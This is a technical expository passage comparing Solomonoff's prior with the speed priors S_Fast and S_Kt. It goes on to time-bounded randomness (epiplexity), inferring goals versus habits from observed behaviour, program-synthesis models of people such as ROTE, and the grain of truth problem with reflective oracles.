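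S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the programs that print x.

The formula penalizes program length twice. Schmidhuber's GUESS, a random procedure that prints strings with the probabilities of S_Fast, shows why. GUESS tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and if this takes i tosses, it allows 2^i steps. It then starts a universal machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the time allowance. Running p for t steps therefore requires an initial allowance of at least 2^|p| · t, and the chance of getting one is about 2^(−|p|)/t. The coin tosses must also produce p, which has a chance of 2^(−|p|), so the probability of both is about 2^(−2|p|)/t.

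Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a version that charges for length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

S_Kt gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kt-cost. If two programs run equally fast and differ by ten bits in length, S_Kt favors the shorter one by 1,024 to 1, the same odds as M, while S_Fast favors it by about a million to 1. Halving the running time doubles a program's weight under either speed prior. A program that is one bit shorter can therefore run twice as long under S_Kt, or four times as long under S_Fast, and keep the same weight. Relative to length, S_Fast, the original speed prior, penalizes slow programs less than S_Kt does.

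S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. If every program for a string takes more than t steps, each term in the string's sum is less than 2^(−|p|)/t. The weights 2^(−|p|) of the programs for all such strings add up to at most 1, so these strings have a total probability of at most 1/t.

Both priors also justify their name, because in the long run only fast programs matter. Suppose a program of length k prints the first n symbols in n steps. Under S_Kt, this program has a weight of 2^(−k)/n, and all the programs that need at least n² steps have a combined weight of at most 1/n². The ratio of the slow programs' combined weight to the fast program's weight is therefore at most 2^k/n. This bound tends to zero as n grows, but for k = 100 it doesn't guarantee that the fast program outweighs the slow ones until n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰. On records of ordinary length, a slow program that is a few dozen bits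 shorter can still outweigh a fast one.

The choice of universal machine can matter more here than it does for M, because one machine usually needs extra time, as well as a translator, to simulate another. If simulating t steps takes t² steps, changing machines adds the translator's length plus log₂ t to a program's Kt value. The log₂ t term grows without limit as the data get longer, so a slowly growing term replaces the invariance theorem's constant, unless the machines can simulate each other with only a constant slowdown.

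### What the speed priors can predict

As with M, the total error of a speed prior S on the data x is at most −ln S(x). Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints a sequence and takes n² steps for the first n symbols. After a million symbols, log₂ n² is about 40. The bound is then about 721 (1,040 ln 2) for S_Kt and about 1,414 (2,040 ln 2) for S_Fast, compared with about 693 (1,000 ln 2) for M.

The bounds for the two speed priors keep growing, unlike M's, because the true program's weight shrinks as its running time rises. For any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, these bounds grow like the logarithm of n. Filan and colleagues prove that the number of errors on such sequences grows at most logarithmically under either speed prior.

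S_Kt has a guarantee for random sources too. The source μ must be *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a program can calculate the probability μ(x) to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of x. Let L be the expected loss, over n symbols, of a predictor that knows μ. If each mistake costs 1, L is the expected number of mistakes. The predictor based on S_Kt has an expected loss of at most

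L + 2D + 2√(L·D),

where D grows no faster than log n. Since L is at most n, the extra loss is at most of the order of √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol tends to zero.

If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, a predictor that knows these odds will be wrong about 100,000 times in a million tosses. If D were 50 (an invented figure, since its size depends on the source), S_Kt would make fewer than 4,600 additional mistakes. M has a bound of the same form, but its D stays below a constant.

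The proof compares S_Kt with the true source in four steps.

1. Turn the source into a machine. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each string of a given length, so that the interval for x has a width of about μ(x). Subdivide each interval as strings get longer. The machine reads its input bits as a binary fraction, and prints x as soon as the bits place the fraction inside the interval for x. Any interval contains one at least a quarter as wide that a finite string of bits can pick out, so some input of about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits makes the machine print x.
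2. Bound the time. To print n symbols, the machine calculates about 2n probabilities, and each calculation takes polynomial time. Reading the input adds a number of steps proportional to its length.
3. Run this machine on the universal one, which costs a fixed number of bits and a polynomial slowdown. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n and log₂(1/μ(x)).
4. Take D to be the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)). The logarithm turns the polynomial into a multiple of log n, and a general theorem of Hutter's, which holds for any prior, converts D into the bound on the loss.

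The same argument fails for S_Fast at the third step. Because S_Fast penalizes length twice, an input of log₂(1/μ(x)) bits contributes μ(x)² instead of μ(x). D then includes the entropy of the data, which is n bits for n fair coin tosses, so the bound allows n errors in n predictions and rules nothing out. For a deterministic sequence, μ(x) is 1, so squaring it does not weaken the bound.

Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast lacks the guarantee for random sources, but they leave the question open. Squaring probabilities illustrates what might go wrong. If two symbols have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, squaring gives 0.81 and 0.01, and rescaling these to add up to one gives the likelier symbol almost 99 percent. If S_Fast behaved like this at each step, its predictor would usually pick the right symbol but would be far too confident. That would be a serious defect in predicting people,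 whose behaviour is noisy.

### How long the predictions take to compute

Schmidhuber showed that programs can compute S_Fast to any accuracy, and Filan and colleagues worked out how long this takes. The program runs FAST and stops when the remaining phases contribute too little to affect the desired accuracy. After k phases, the rest contribute at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast. Every string x of n bits has a fast program that copies x from its own text. This program is slightly longer than n bits, so S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^(−2n), divided by a polynomial. Slightly more than 2n phases are therefore enough, and running them takes about 4ⁿ steps times a polynomial.

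For S_Kt the remainder shrinks much more slowly. There can be around 2^(k+1) programs of length k + 1, each weighted by 2^(−k−1) divided by its running time. Since a program needs at least k + 1 steps to read its own text, these programs could together contribute up to 1/(k + 1). Getting the remainder well below 2^(−n) therefore takes more than 2ⁿ phases, and the number of steps is doubly exponential in n. For ten bits of data, ignoring polynomial factors, S_Fast takes about a million steps (4¹⁰), while S_Kt takes about 10³⁰⁸ (2 to the power of 2¹⁰). The double penalty that weakens S_Fast's guarantee also makes it much quicker to compute.

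No program can compute either prior in polynomial time, by the same argument that shows M to be incomputable, applied to polynomial-time programs.

If a program p prints a sequence in polynomial time, then computing S_Fast along that sequence also takes polynomial time, while computing S_Kt takes exponential time. However, the polynomial for S_Fast contains the factor 2^(2|p|), which is about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program, so the result is of no practical help.

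| | M | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of program p | 2^(−\|p\|) | about 2^(−2\|p\|)/t | 2^(−\|p\|)/t |
| Errors on a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | finite total | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss on a random source estimable in polynomial time | order √n | no useful bound known | order √(n log n) |
| Time to compute for n bits of data | incomputable | exponential | at most doubly exponential |
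| Time along a polynomial-time sequence | incomputable | polynomial | at most exponential |

### A sequence that only M learns

The priors make different predictions when the only short program is extremely slow. Suppose a 200-bit program prints an infinite sequence of bits, spending 8ⁿ steps on the nth bit, and no faster program can predict these bits better than chance. 8ⁿ steps is a natural running time to study because a program that computed S_Fast's predictions in order to defeat them would need fewer steps than that for each bit once n is large.

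The competing program copies the bits from its own text. If its instructions take 20 bits, it needs n + 20 bits and about n steps to print the first n bits. There is one such program for every possible continuation, so as a group they favor neither value for the next bit, with half their weight on 0 and half on 1.

The table gives minus the base-2 logarithm of each program's weight. The slow program takes a little over 8ⁿ steps in total, which adds about 3n bits to this value under both speed priors.

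| Bits seen | M: slow / copying | S_Kt: slow / copying | S_Fast: slow / copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 / 120 | 500 / 127 | 700 / 247 |
| 200 | 200 / 220 | 800 / 228 | 1,000 / 448 |
| 400 | 200 / 420 | 1,400 / 429 | 1,600 / 849 |

Under M, the slow program outweighs the copying program after 180 bits. By the 200th bit its weight is 2²⁰ times as large, and M predicts the next bit almost with certainty. M's error is about one half on each of the first 180 or so bits, for a total of about 90, which is well within the bound of 200 ln 2, or about 139.

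With every symbol, the slow program loses about two bits of weight relative to the copying program under S_Kt, and about one under S_Fast. It also starts with less weight, so both predictors treat the sequence as coin flips forever. (Under S_Fast, each continuation gets a probability of only about a quarter before rescaling, because each extra bit of program lowers the weight by two bits. Rescaling raises both probabilities to one half.) These errors don't contradict the guarantees, which cover only sources that take polynomial time.

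The same arithmetic shows where the two speed priors differ. If printing n bits takes about cⁿ steps, the slow program's penalty rises by log₂ c bits with each symbol, while the copying program's rises by about one bit under S_Kt and by two under S_Fast. S_Kt therefore learns the sequence only if c is less than 2, and S_Fast learns it if c is less than 4. If the nth bit takes 3ⁿ steps, S_Fast learns the sequence after about 850 bits and S_Kt never does.

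Nobody will come across such a sequence at full length. The 30th bit of the first example takes about 10²⁷ steps to compute, and the 180th, where M's predictions would begin to reflect the pattern, takes more than 10¹⁶². M's advantage could show up only if something in nature produced the bits without carrying out these steps one by one.

### Randomness for an observer with limited time

A speed prior penalizes hypotheses for their running time but does not limit the predictor's own running time. One example where this matters is a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a long one that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.

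Suppose a generator has 2,000 bits of code and stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kt complexity exceeds 2,256 bits by at most a few dozen, since a single fast program contains both the code and the seed. Both speed priors therefore predict the output almost perfectly after the first few thousand bits. But computing those predictions in effect requires finding the right seed among 2²⁵⁶ candidates. An observer who can't do that search will do no better than chance on any of the million bits.

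Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures of information that depend on what the observer has time to compute. They fix a time limit T and consider only probabilistic models that can both generate strings and calculate their probabilities within T. For a random source X, they choose the model P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the model's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. The second term, for the best model, is the *time-bounded entropy* of X. It measures what looks random to the observer. The length of the best model is the *epiplexity* of X, and it measures the structure the observer can find.

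Fair coin flips have the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model assigns every string the same probability. An alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either. For a secure generator with n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that the polynomial-time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of n, apart from a term for the small chance of telling the output from true randomness. The epiplexity is close to a constant. The ordinary entropy of the output is only the length of the seed, and its Kt complexity is also low. The same million bits are therefore simple under M and both speed priors, but random under a measure that limits the observer's computing time.

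Computation can create information for an observer with limited time. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. An observer with unlimited time needs only the starting position and a short program that applies these rules to predict everything that happens on the grid. An observer who can't run every step may do better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge, such as gliders, and how they interact. The best model for this observer can be longer than the program that generated the data.

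It is still unclear how much structure of this kind there can be. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are sources of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n. They acknowledge that this lower bound is very small compared with what some natural data seem to contain. Searching over all programs is infeasible, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One estimate adds up the amount by which a network's prediction error exceeds its final level over the course of training.

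Epiplexity, like Vovk's method, depends on a time limit that someone has to choose. It also selects a single best model, whereas a speed prior keeps all of them. A time limit is realistic for predicting a person, because the observer's own resources determine which patterns in the person's behaviour are usable. As a result, two observers with different computers can correctly reach different conclusions about what is random.

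### Whether nature economises

Schmidhuber offers the speed prior as a description of the universe as well as a tool. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes using FAST, the most efficient way to compute them all. Observers inside one of these universes don't know which phase of FAST they are in. They should assume that a phase requiring a lot of computation is unlikely, since anyone who provides computing resources tends to be less willing to do so as the amount required grows.

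In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) lists what follows if a speed prior selected our universe. The probability that the universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), so the chance of its lasting a thousand times longer is at most about one in a thousand. This assumes that later years take at least as much computation as earlier ones. Apparent randomness in physics must come from a fast pseudorandom generator, and closer study of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton at a seemingly random moment, might reveal the pattern. Algorithms that depend on truly random input will not scale well. Quantum computers will not scale well either, because large ones would require too much computation.

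The obvious objection is that the universe need not be quick to compute. Physicists have found no limit on the number of computing steps it can use, and quantum mechanics seems to require a great many. A general description of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Either nature does an enormous amount of computation by the standards of an ordinary computer, or there is a shortcut that nobody has found. Schmidhuber expects either a shortcut or a failure of quantum mechanics at large scales.

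Quantum computing makes this partly testable. In his later Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber makes the narrower prediction that some quantum machines, such as those that simulate quantum systems, may work well, but universal ones that could break cryptographic codes will not. A working universal machine would be strong evidence against the speed prior as a theory of nature, though not conclusive, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't break the same codes quickly. The prediction about beta decay is harder to refute. Schmidhuber admits that a search could confirm it but might never disprove it, because the generator may just be well hidden.

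The objection also applies to the definition of the prior. Running time is the number of steps a chosen machine takes, and Schmidhuber chose an ordinary Turing machine. A quantum computer can print the same strings but may need exponentially fewer steps for some of them. A speed prior defined on a quantum machine would give no reason to expect quantum computers to fail.

The error bounds don't depend on this dispute, because S_Kt predicts well whenever the source being predicted is estimable in polynomial time. There are independent reasons to expect a human brain to meet roughly this condition. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a decision made within a second can't involve a long chain of steps, although billions of neurons may take part in each one. An online essay, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), discusses the further claim that natural selection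 imposed something like a speed prior on human thinking, but objects that genes and culture have put much more into human values than a preference for speed could explain.

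## How each prior explains an observed agent

A woman walks the same route to work every day. She may work out the best route each morning, or she may turn left at the bank out of habit. An observer who sees only her turns can explain them with at least three kinds of program.

Suppose the town has 500 junctions with four streets at each, and every program receives an up-to-date map as input. A *lookup table* stores a two-bit direction for each junction, so it takes 1,000 bits, and reading an entry takes almost no time. A *habit* program stores a few rules, such as "left at the bank", and is shorter because it covers only the streets she uses. A *search* program stores the position of her office and a general method for finding the best route. It may be the shortest, but it has to compare many routes before each turn.

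A table that allows for the closure of any one street needs about a million bits (500 junctions × 1,001 conditions × 2 bits). The search program stays the same length because the map it already receives shows any closures.

Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes a similar comparison between two players of noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first player still plays perfectly under the new rules, but the second loses to almost anyone. Before the rules change, an observer's guess about which player is which depends entirely on the prior.

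### A goal-seeker and a habit

Two deterministic programs might both fit everything the observer has seen of the woman's walks. The goal-seeking program is 300 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million) per decision. The habit program is 312 bits long and takes 2⁶ steps (64) per decision. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a person's habits in bits.

The table gives minus the base-2 logarithm of each program's weight after one decision, so a program that scores one bit lower than another has twice the weight. The last row uses an assumed weight of 2 to the power of minus the KT score, because KT complexity is not itself a prior.

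| Measure | Goal-seeker | Habit | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 300 | 312 | 4,096 to 1 for the goal-seeker |
| S_Kt | 300 + 20 = 320 | 312 + 6 = 318 | 4 to 1 for habit |
| S_Fast | 600 + 20 = 620 | 624 + 6 = 630 | about 1,024 to 1 for the goal-seeker |
| KT | 300 + 1,048,576 = 1,048,876 | 312 + 64 = 376 | 2^1,048,500 to 1 for habit |

Watching her for longer does not change these odds. Over n decisions, both running times grow by a factor of n, which adds log₂ n to both scores under either speed prior. KT is unaffected because it counts only the steps for a single decision.

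The goal-seeker is 12 bits shorter but takes 2¹⁴ times as long to run, which is 14 doublings. S_Kt counts each doubling as one bit of length, so the saving is two bits too small. S_Fast counts length twice, so the saving is worth 24 bits against the 14 for time, and S_Fast favors the slower goal-seeker, as M does. With a slowdown of 14 doublings, the two speed priors disagree whenever the goal-seeker saves more than 7 bits and fewer than 14.

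A gap of 12 bits is far smaller than the length of most translators between programming languages, so a language with a short command for following landmarks could reverse M's ranking. The odds under S_Kt are even closer, at 4 to 1 for habit, and a machine that ran the search eight times faster would change them to 2 to 1 for the goal-seeker.

There are also programs between these two. Suppose a 308-bit program searches for the best route once, stores it, and then follows it at 64 steps per decision. S_Kt penalizes total running time, so the single search matters less as the record grows. Under S_Kt, this program has almost the same weight as the habit program after 1,000 decisions and outweighs it by about 14 to 1 after 100,000. Under M, the original goal-seeker still outweighs this program by 256 to 1, because avoiding repeated work does not increase a program's weight.

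### Blocking the usual route

One morning a fence closes the street she normally takes. The goal-seeker predicts a detour, and the habit program predicts that she will walk her usual route up to the fence. If these were the only two programs, the probability of a detour would be 99.98 percent under M, 99.9 percent under S_Fast, 20 percent under S_Kt and almost zero under KT.

If she takes the detour, the habit program has failed and all four predictors switch to the goal-seeker. With programs that allow for slips, the change is more gradual. If each program assigns its own prediction a probability of 90 percent, a single detour multiplies the odds for the goal-seeker by nine, which turns S_Kt's 4 to 1 for habit into 9 to 4 for the goal-seeker. Under KT it would take about 331,000 detours to do the same. If she walks up to the fence instead, habit becomes more probable than the goal-seeker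 under M after four such mornings.

After one detour, an observer can also repair the habit explanation by adding a rule such as "if that street is closed, turn right at the baker's". If the rule takes 15 bits, the repaired program has 327 bits and an S_Kt score of 333. The goal-seeker scores 320, so S_Kt now favours it by 8,192 to 1. When a street elsewhere in town closes next, S_Kt will predict a detour. KT would keep favouring the habit explanation until that explanation contained about 70,000 such rules.

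The program that searches once and stores the route predicts a detour if it searches again whenever the stored route fails, and the old path if it never searches again. S_Kt gives a lot of weight to programs of this kind, so its prediction at the fence would depend on which version is shorter.

### When a goal compresses behaviour

A goal is useful to a predictor if describing the goal and a method of pursuing it takes fewer bits than describing the behaviour they explain. The saving is largest when the same goal explains actions in many different situations. The goal of reaching her office explains the woman's turns from any starting point and around any street closure, while a habit program must include new rules for each. If she always walks the same route on open streets, the goal compresses little.

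The saving also depends on how well she pursues the goal. With four possible actions, writing down each one takes two bits. Suppose she takes the best action for her goal 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Once the observer knows the goal, recording her action takes about 0.63 bits on average. The total saving therefore exceeds the length of a 300-bit program after about 220 decisions, or about 1,450 if she takes the best action only half the time. Regular mistakes can take fewer bits to describe than random ones, because one rule may cover them all, but the rule makes the program longer.

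Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguishes the *physical stance*, which predicts a thing's behavior from its make-up and the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, which predicts it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The first example is a thrown stone, which follows a parabola. Explaining its path by a desire to reach the ground still leaves the parabola unexplained, so Newton's laws alone are simpler. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The third is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

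"Win at Go" predicts no moves until someone adds a method for finding them. A perfect search would choose different moves from AlphaGo wherever AlphaGo plays imperfectly, and correcting each one would add bits to the description. A program that trains the network from scratch and then runs it may be a better short description. M penalises only the length of the training code. S_Kt also counts the logarithm of the training time, but 10²⁰ steps (an invented figure) would add only 66 bits. So a network with a billion stored numbers can be simple under both priors. But KT would count every one of the 10²⁰ steps, so it would favour storing the numbers.

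Explaining a policy by a goal does not always shorten its description. For any policy, there is a reward function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 to anything else. The policy maximizes this reward, but the reward function has to contain the policy, so its description is no shorter than the policy's.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation. They consider a system that receives inputs x and returns outputs y, and they compare two ways of describing it. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a reward function together with a planner that looks for the best actions. M_d is a Bayesian mixture over devices and M_g is one over agents. If each mixture starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

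P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device reacts only to its context, which is what is directly in front of it and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four last moves, there are 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices. The device mixture learns how often each move follows each context. If a context comes up ten times and the same move follows every time, the mixture gives those ten moves together a probability of 1/286, whereas choosing moves uniformly at random would give them about one in a million.

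An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and another move with probability ε, and the mixture averages over all values of ε. If there is always a single best move for one balloon and the triangle takes it 20 times in a row, those moves have probability 1/21 given that goal. Two mistakes among the 20 moves reduce this to about 1 in 36,000.

The table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the moves. Lower numbers mean a better explanation.

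| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent, if goals can change |
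| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, 92 percent |

The clumsy walk to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct walk to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and no simple reaction to nearby cells would get the triangle there, which outweighs the mistakes that count against the agent explanation. A rule for turning at a wall describes wall-following much more simply than a goal of avoiding walls does, even though the behavior looks purposeful at first. Random moves are about equally hard to explain either way, and both mixtures do slightly worse than uniform guessing, which would score 138.6 for a hundred choices among four moves.

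When the triangle changes goals, the result depends on how the observer models agents. A model in which agents have one fixed goal explains the triangle's path very badly, with a score of 92.1, so the observer would classify the triangle as a device. Orseau and colleagues therefore added a small probability of changing goals, 1/(t + 1) at step t, which improved the score to 30.3.

The odds that a system is an agent depend just as much on what counts as a device. The devices in the experiment can't plan, so the odds for an agent can grow without limit. If the devices include every program, as under the Solomonoff prior, the invariance theorem limits those odds. If an interpreter of c bits can run any agent as a device, the odds for "agent" cannot exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

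Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices, which weakens this limit but creates an imbalance. Their method penalizes agents for the length of the reward function but not for planning time, so if devices are penalized for running time, almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length ℓ(u) of the reward function u, which gives it a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)). This makes all agents less likely but still ignores how much planning each goal requires. In the example of the woman's walk, both programs were penalized for their own running time, so no such correction was necessary.

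### Goals in a physical system

A researcher who sets up a grid decides in advance where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without that decision. His purpose is ethical, as preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible, and this requires some way to find the preferences in a world made only of physics. He uses cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life. Any pattern of values on a finite set of cells counts as a *structure*. The probability that a structure s at time i has the utility function u, which plays the same role as a reward function, is

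P(u | s, i) = P(s, i | u) · P(u) / P(s, i).

The prior P(u) can be a Solomonoff-style prior that favours utility functions with short descriptions. P(s, i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent trying to maximize u would choose to place the structure s at time i. Oesterheld uses this imaginary choice to say what it means to have a goal, and he accepts that a physical system has no "true intentions" beyond its structure.

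This rules out goals that almost anything would serve. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, rises around nearly every structure, but people don't conclude that everything wants more disorder. Suppose that, of a million possible structures in a region, half a million serve one goal equally well and only ten serve another equally well. Someone with the first goal would choose any particular structure that serves it with a probability of 1/500,000. For someone with the second goal, the probability would be 1/10. Observing one of those ten supports the second goal 50,000 times as strongly as the first. Oesterheld has no separate category for devices, and expects meaningless structures to get constant utility functions, which assign every outcome the same value.

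He describes the priors as ultimately subjective. The likelihood also depends on a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which one is right. Even a perfect inference would not determine the scale of the utility function, because u and 2u describe the same preferences but give the individual different weight in a sum of many individuals' welfare.

### Predicting people with short programs

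No one can search all programs for the one that best explains a person's behaviour, but large language models can write plausible candidates. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a system called ROTE on this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They note that a lot of everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, an observer can predict that someone will wait for a green light and then cross without knowing where that person is going.

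ROTE works in four steps.

1. A language model reads a short record of observations and actions and writes up to 30 Python programs that might have produced it. The instructions ask for short, fast, deterministic code.
2. Each program's predicted action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε. Multiplying these probabilities over the record shows how well the program fits.
3. ROTE multiplies the fit by a prior weight, and asks the language model to replace programs that fit very badly.
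4. The remaining programs vote on the next action in proportion to their weights.

The prior weight is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. Jha and colleagues cite Solomonoff's theory in support of short programs, but this weight is not 2^(−|p|) and has no term for running time. It also isn't strictly a prior, because the language model writes the program with the record as input, so the same data count twice. Shorter programs did predict better, even though the calculation did not directly reward shortness.

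The main test was a grid world with coloured blocks and six possible actions. The agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. Ten people then acted out the same scripts without seeing the code. Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a neural network that imitates recorded behaviour, a language model that predicts actions directly, and AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs and then computes what a planner would do.

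When predicting several steps ahead, ROTE got 52.2 percent of the scripted agents' actions right, and the best baseline that used a language model got 34.0 percent. For the people, the figures were 32.9 and 17.6 percent. Guessing among six actions would get about 17 percent, so the baseline barely beat chance at predicting people. In a household simulator with language-model agents, ROTE predicted 53.7 percent of next actions, against 33.3 percent. It also beat the imitating network in all these tests. Its programs worked on new grids without further inference, and they ran quickly once written, so long predictions took much less computing time than with the other language-model methods.

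Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the human players' next moves, and report that ROTE was as accurate on average as these people. ROTE did better on repetitive patterns, such as walking in an L-shape, while people did much better on some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This difference matters for the choice between goals and habits. People may have recognized the goals after a few moves, and they had also seen three example runs of each player, which ROTE had not.

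The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence that habits explain behaviour better than goals do. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which is worse than guessing and suggests it failed to produce usable answers. The human players had instructions to follow scripts, so the test favoured a method that looks for scripts. When Jha and colleagues forced ROTE to write strict state-by-state routines, its accuracy dropped sharply in the household simulator, where agents pursue goals without seeing everything around them.

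Later studies use freer human behaviour. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The researchers study the simplest programs that fit well instead of the best-fitting ones, and measure simplicity by a software-engineering formula based on the operations and variables in the code. They do not claim to have found the mechanism behind anyone's choices. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) infers programs for the conventions that pairs of people develop when they work together. For agreement with the pairs' behaviour, programs from a language model scored 0.36 in the first block of trials and 0.61 in the second, while programs by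 human annotators scored 0.35 and 0.56. The low scores in the first block suggest that a short program has less to capture before a convention settles.

Errors can have short descriptions too. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) starts with programs that solve visual puzzles correctly and uses a language model to edit them until they reproduce people's wrong answers. Out of 93,855 attempts on 723 puzzles, filtering left 8,246 distinct programs that explain human errors. If a small edit to a correct program reproduces a mistake, the mistake adds few bits to the description, and a goal-based explanation can remain plausible despite it.

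## Predicting agents that are themselves predicting

Many agents choose what to do by predicting other agents that are also predicting them. For example, two pedestrians who meet in a narrow passage each step to the side they expect the other to leave free. The bound of k ln 2 on total error applies only if some program on the predictor's list generates the behaviour. A universal predictor is therefore guaranteed to learn to predict another one only if its list includes agents as powerful as itself.

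### A grain of truth

A Bayesian's error bound requires the true hypothesis to have positive weight. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this idea to games. Their players repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each has a prior over the others' policies and plays a best reply to its beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow, a condition they called a *grain of truth*. Under this assumption, the players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone.

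The condition is hard to meet because each player's policy depends on its prior. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets it, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players consider only policies that cooperate until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any belief about such policies is another policy of the same kind. For example, a player who is sure the other will defect from round 10 should defect from round 9. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set.

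*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains why adding the missing policies one at a time does not help. If the first player's best reply is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's beliefs and so may change its best reply. That new reply may be missing from the first player's list, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs over the policies in it.

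### Why universal predictors miss one another

The Solomonoff prior M gives positive weight to every program. But an agent that works out M's predictions and acts on them is not a program, because no program can compute M. So when two such agents meet, neither is among the programs the other considers. One of them may still happen to behave in a computable way, for instance by always defecting, and the other will then learn the pattern, but the theory does not guarantee this.

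The speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues show that no program can approximate the predictions of one of them, S_Kt, in polynomial time. The proof uses a time-limited version of the sequence that would defeat any program for M. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt's predictions, a second program could run it at every step and print whichever symbol it gives the lower probability, breaking ties against the predictor. The predictor would get every symbol wrong, but it should make only about log n mistakes in n symbols, because the second program also runs in polynomial time.

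If the program that builds the sequence were 1,000 bits long and took n⁴ steps to produce n symbols, the error bound would allow about 1,500 mistakes in the first million symbols, but the predictor would make a million. A similar proof works for S_Fast.

Filan and colleagues conclude that M and the speed priors each lie outside the class of sequences they can predict. The argument applies to any class of agents that includes some that can run the predictor and do the opposite. A woman who could work out an observer's forecast could leave her umbrella at home whenever the observer predicted she would take it. To be sure of learning to predict her, the observer needs a method she can't carry out herself.

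### Reflective oracles

The argument assumes that the defiant agent can find out exactly which symbol the predictor rates less likely. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano removed this assumption in 2015 with the *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for information no program could compute. A program queries a reflective oracle with a triple (T, x, p) to find out whether machine T, given the input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T can use random numbers and can query the oracle itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

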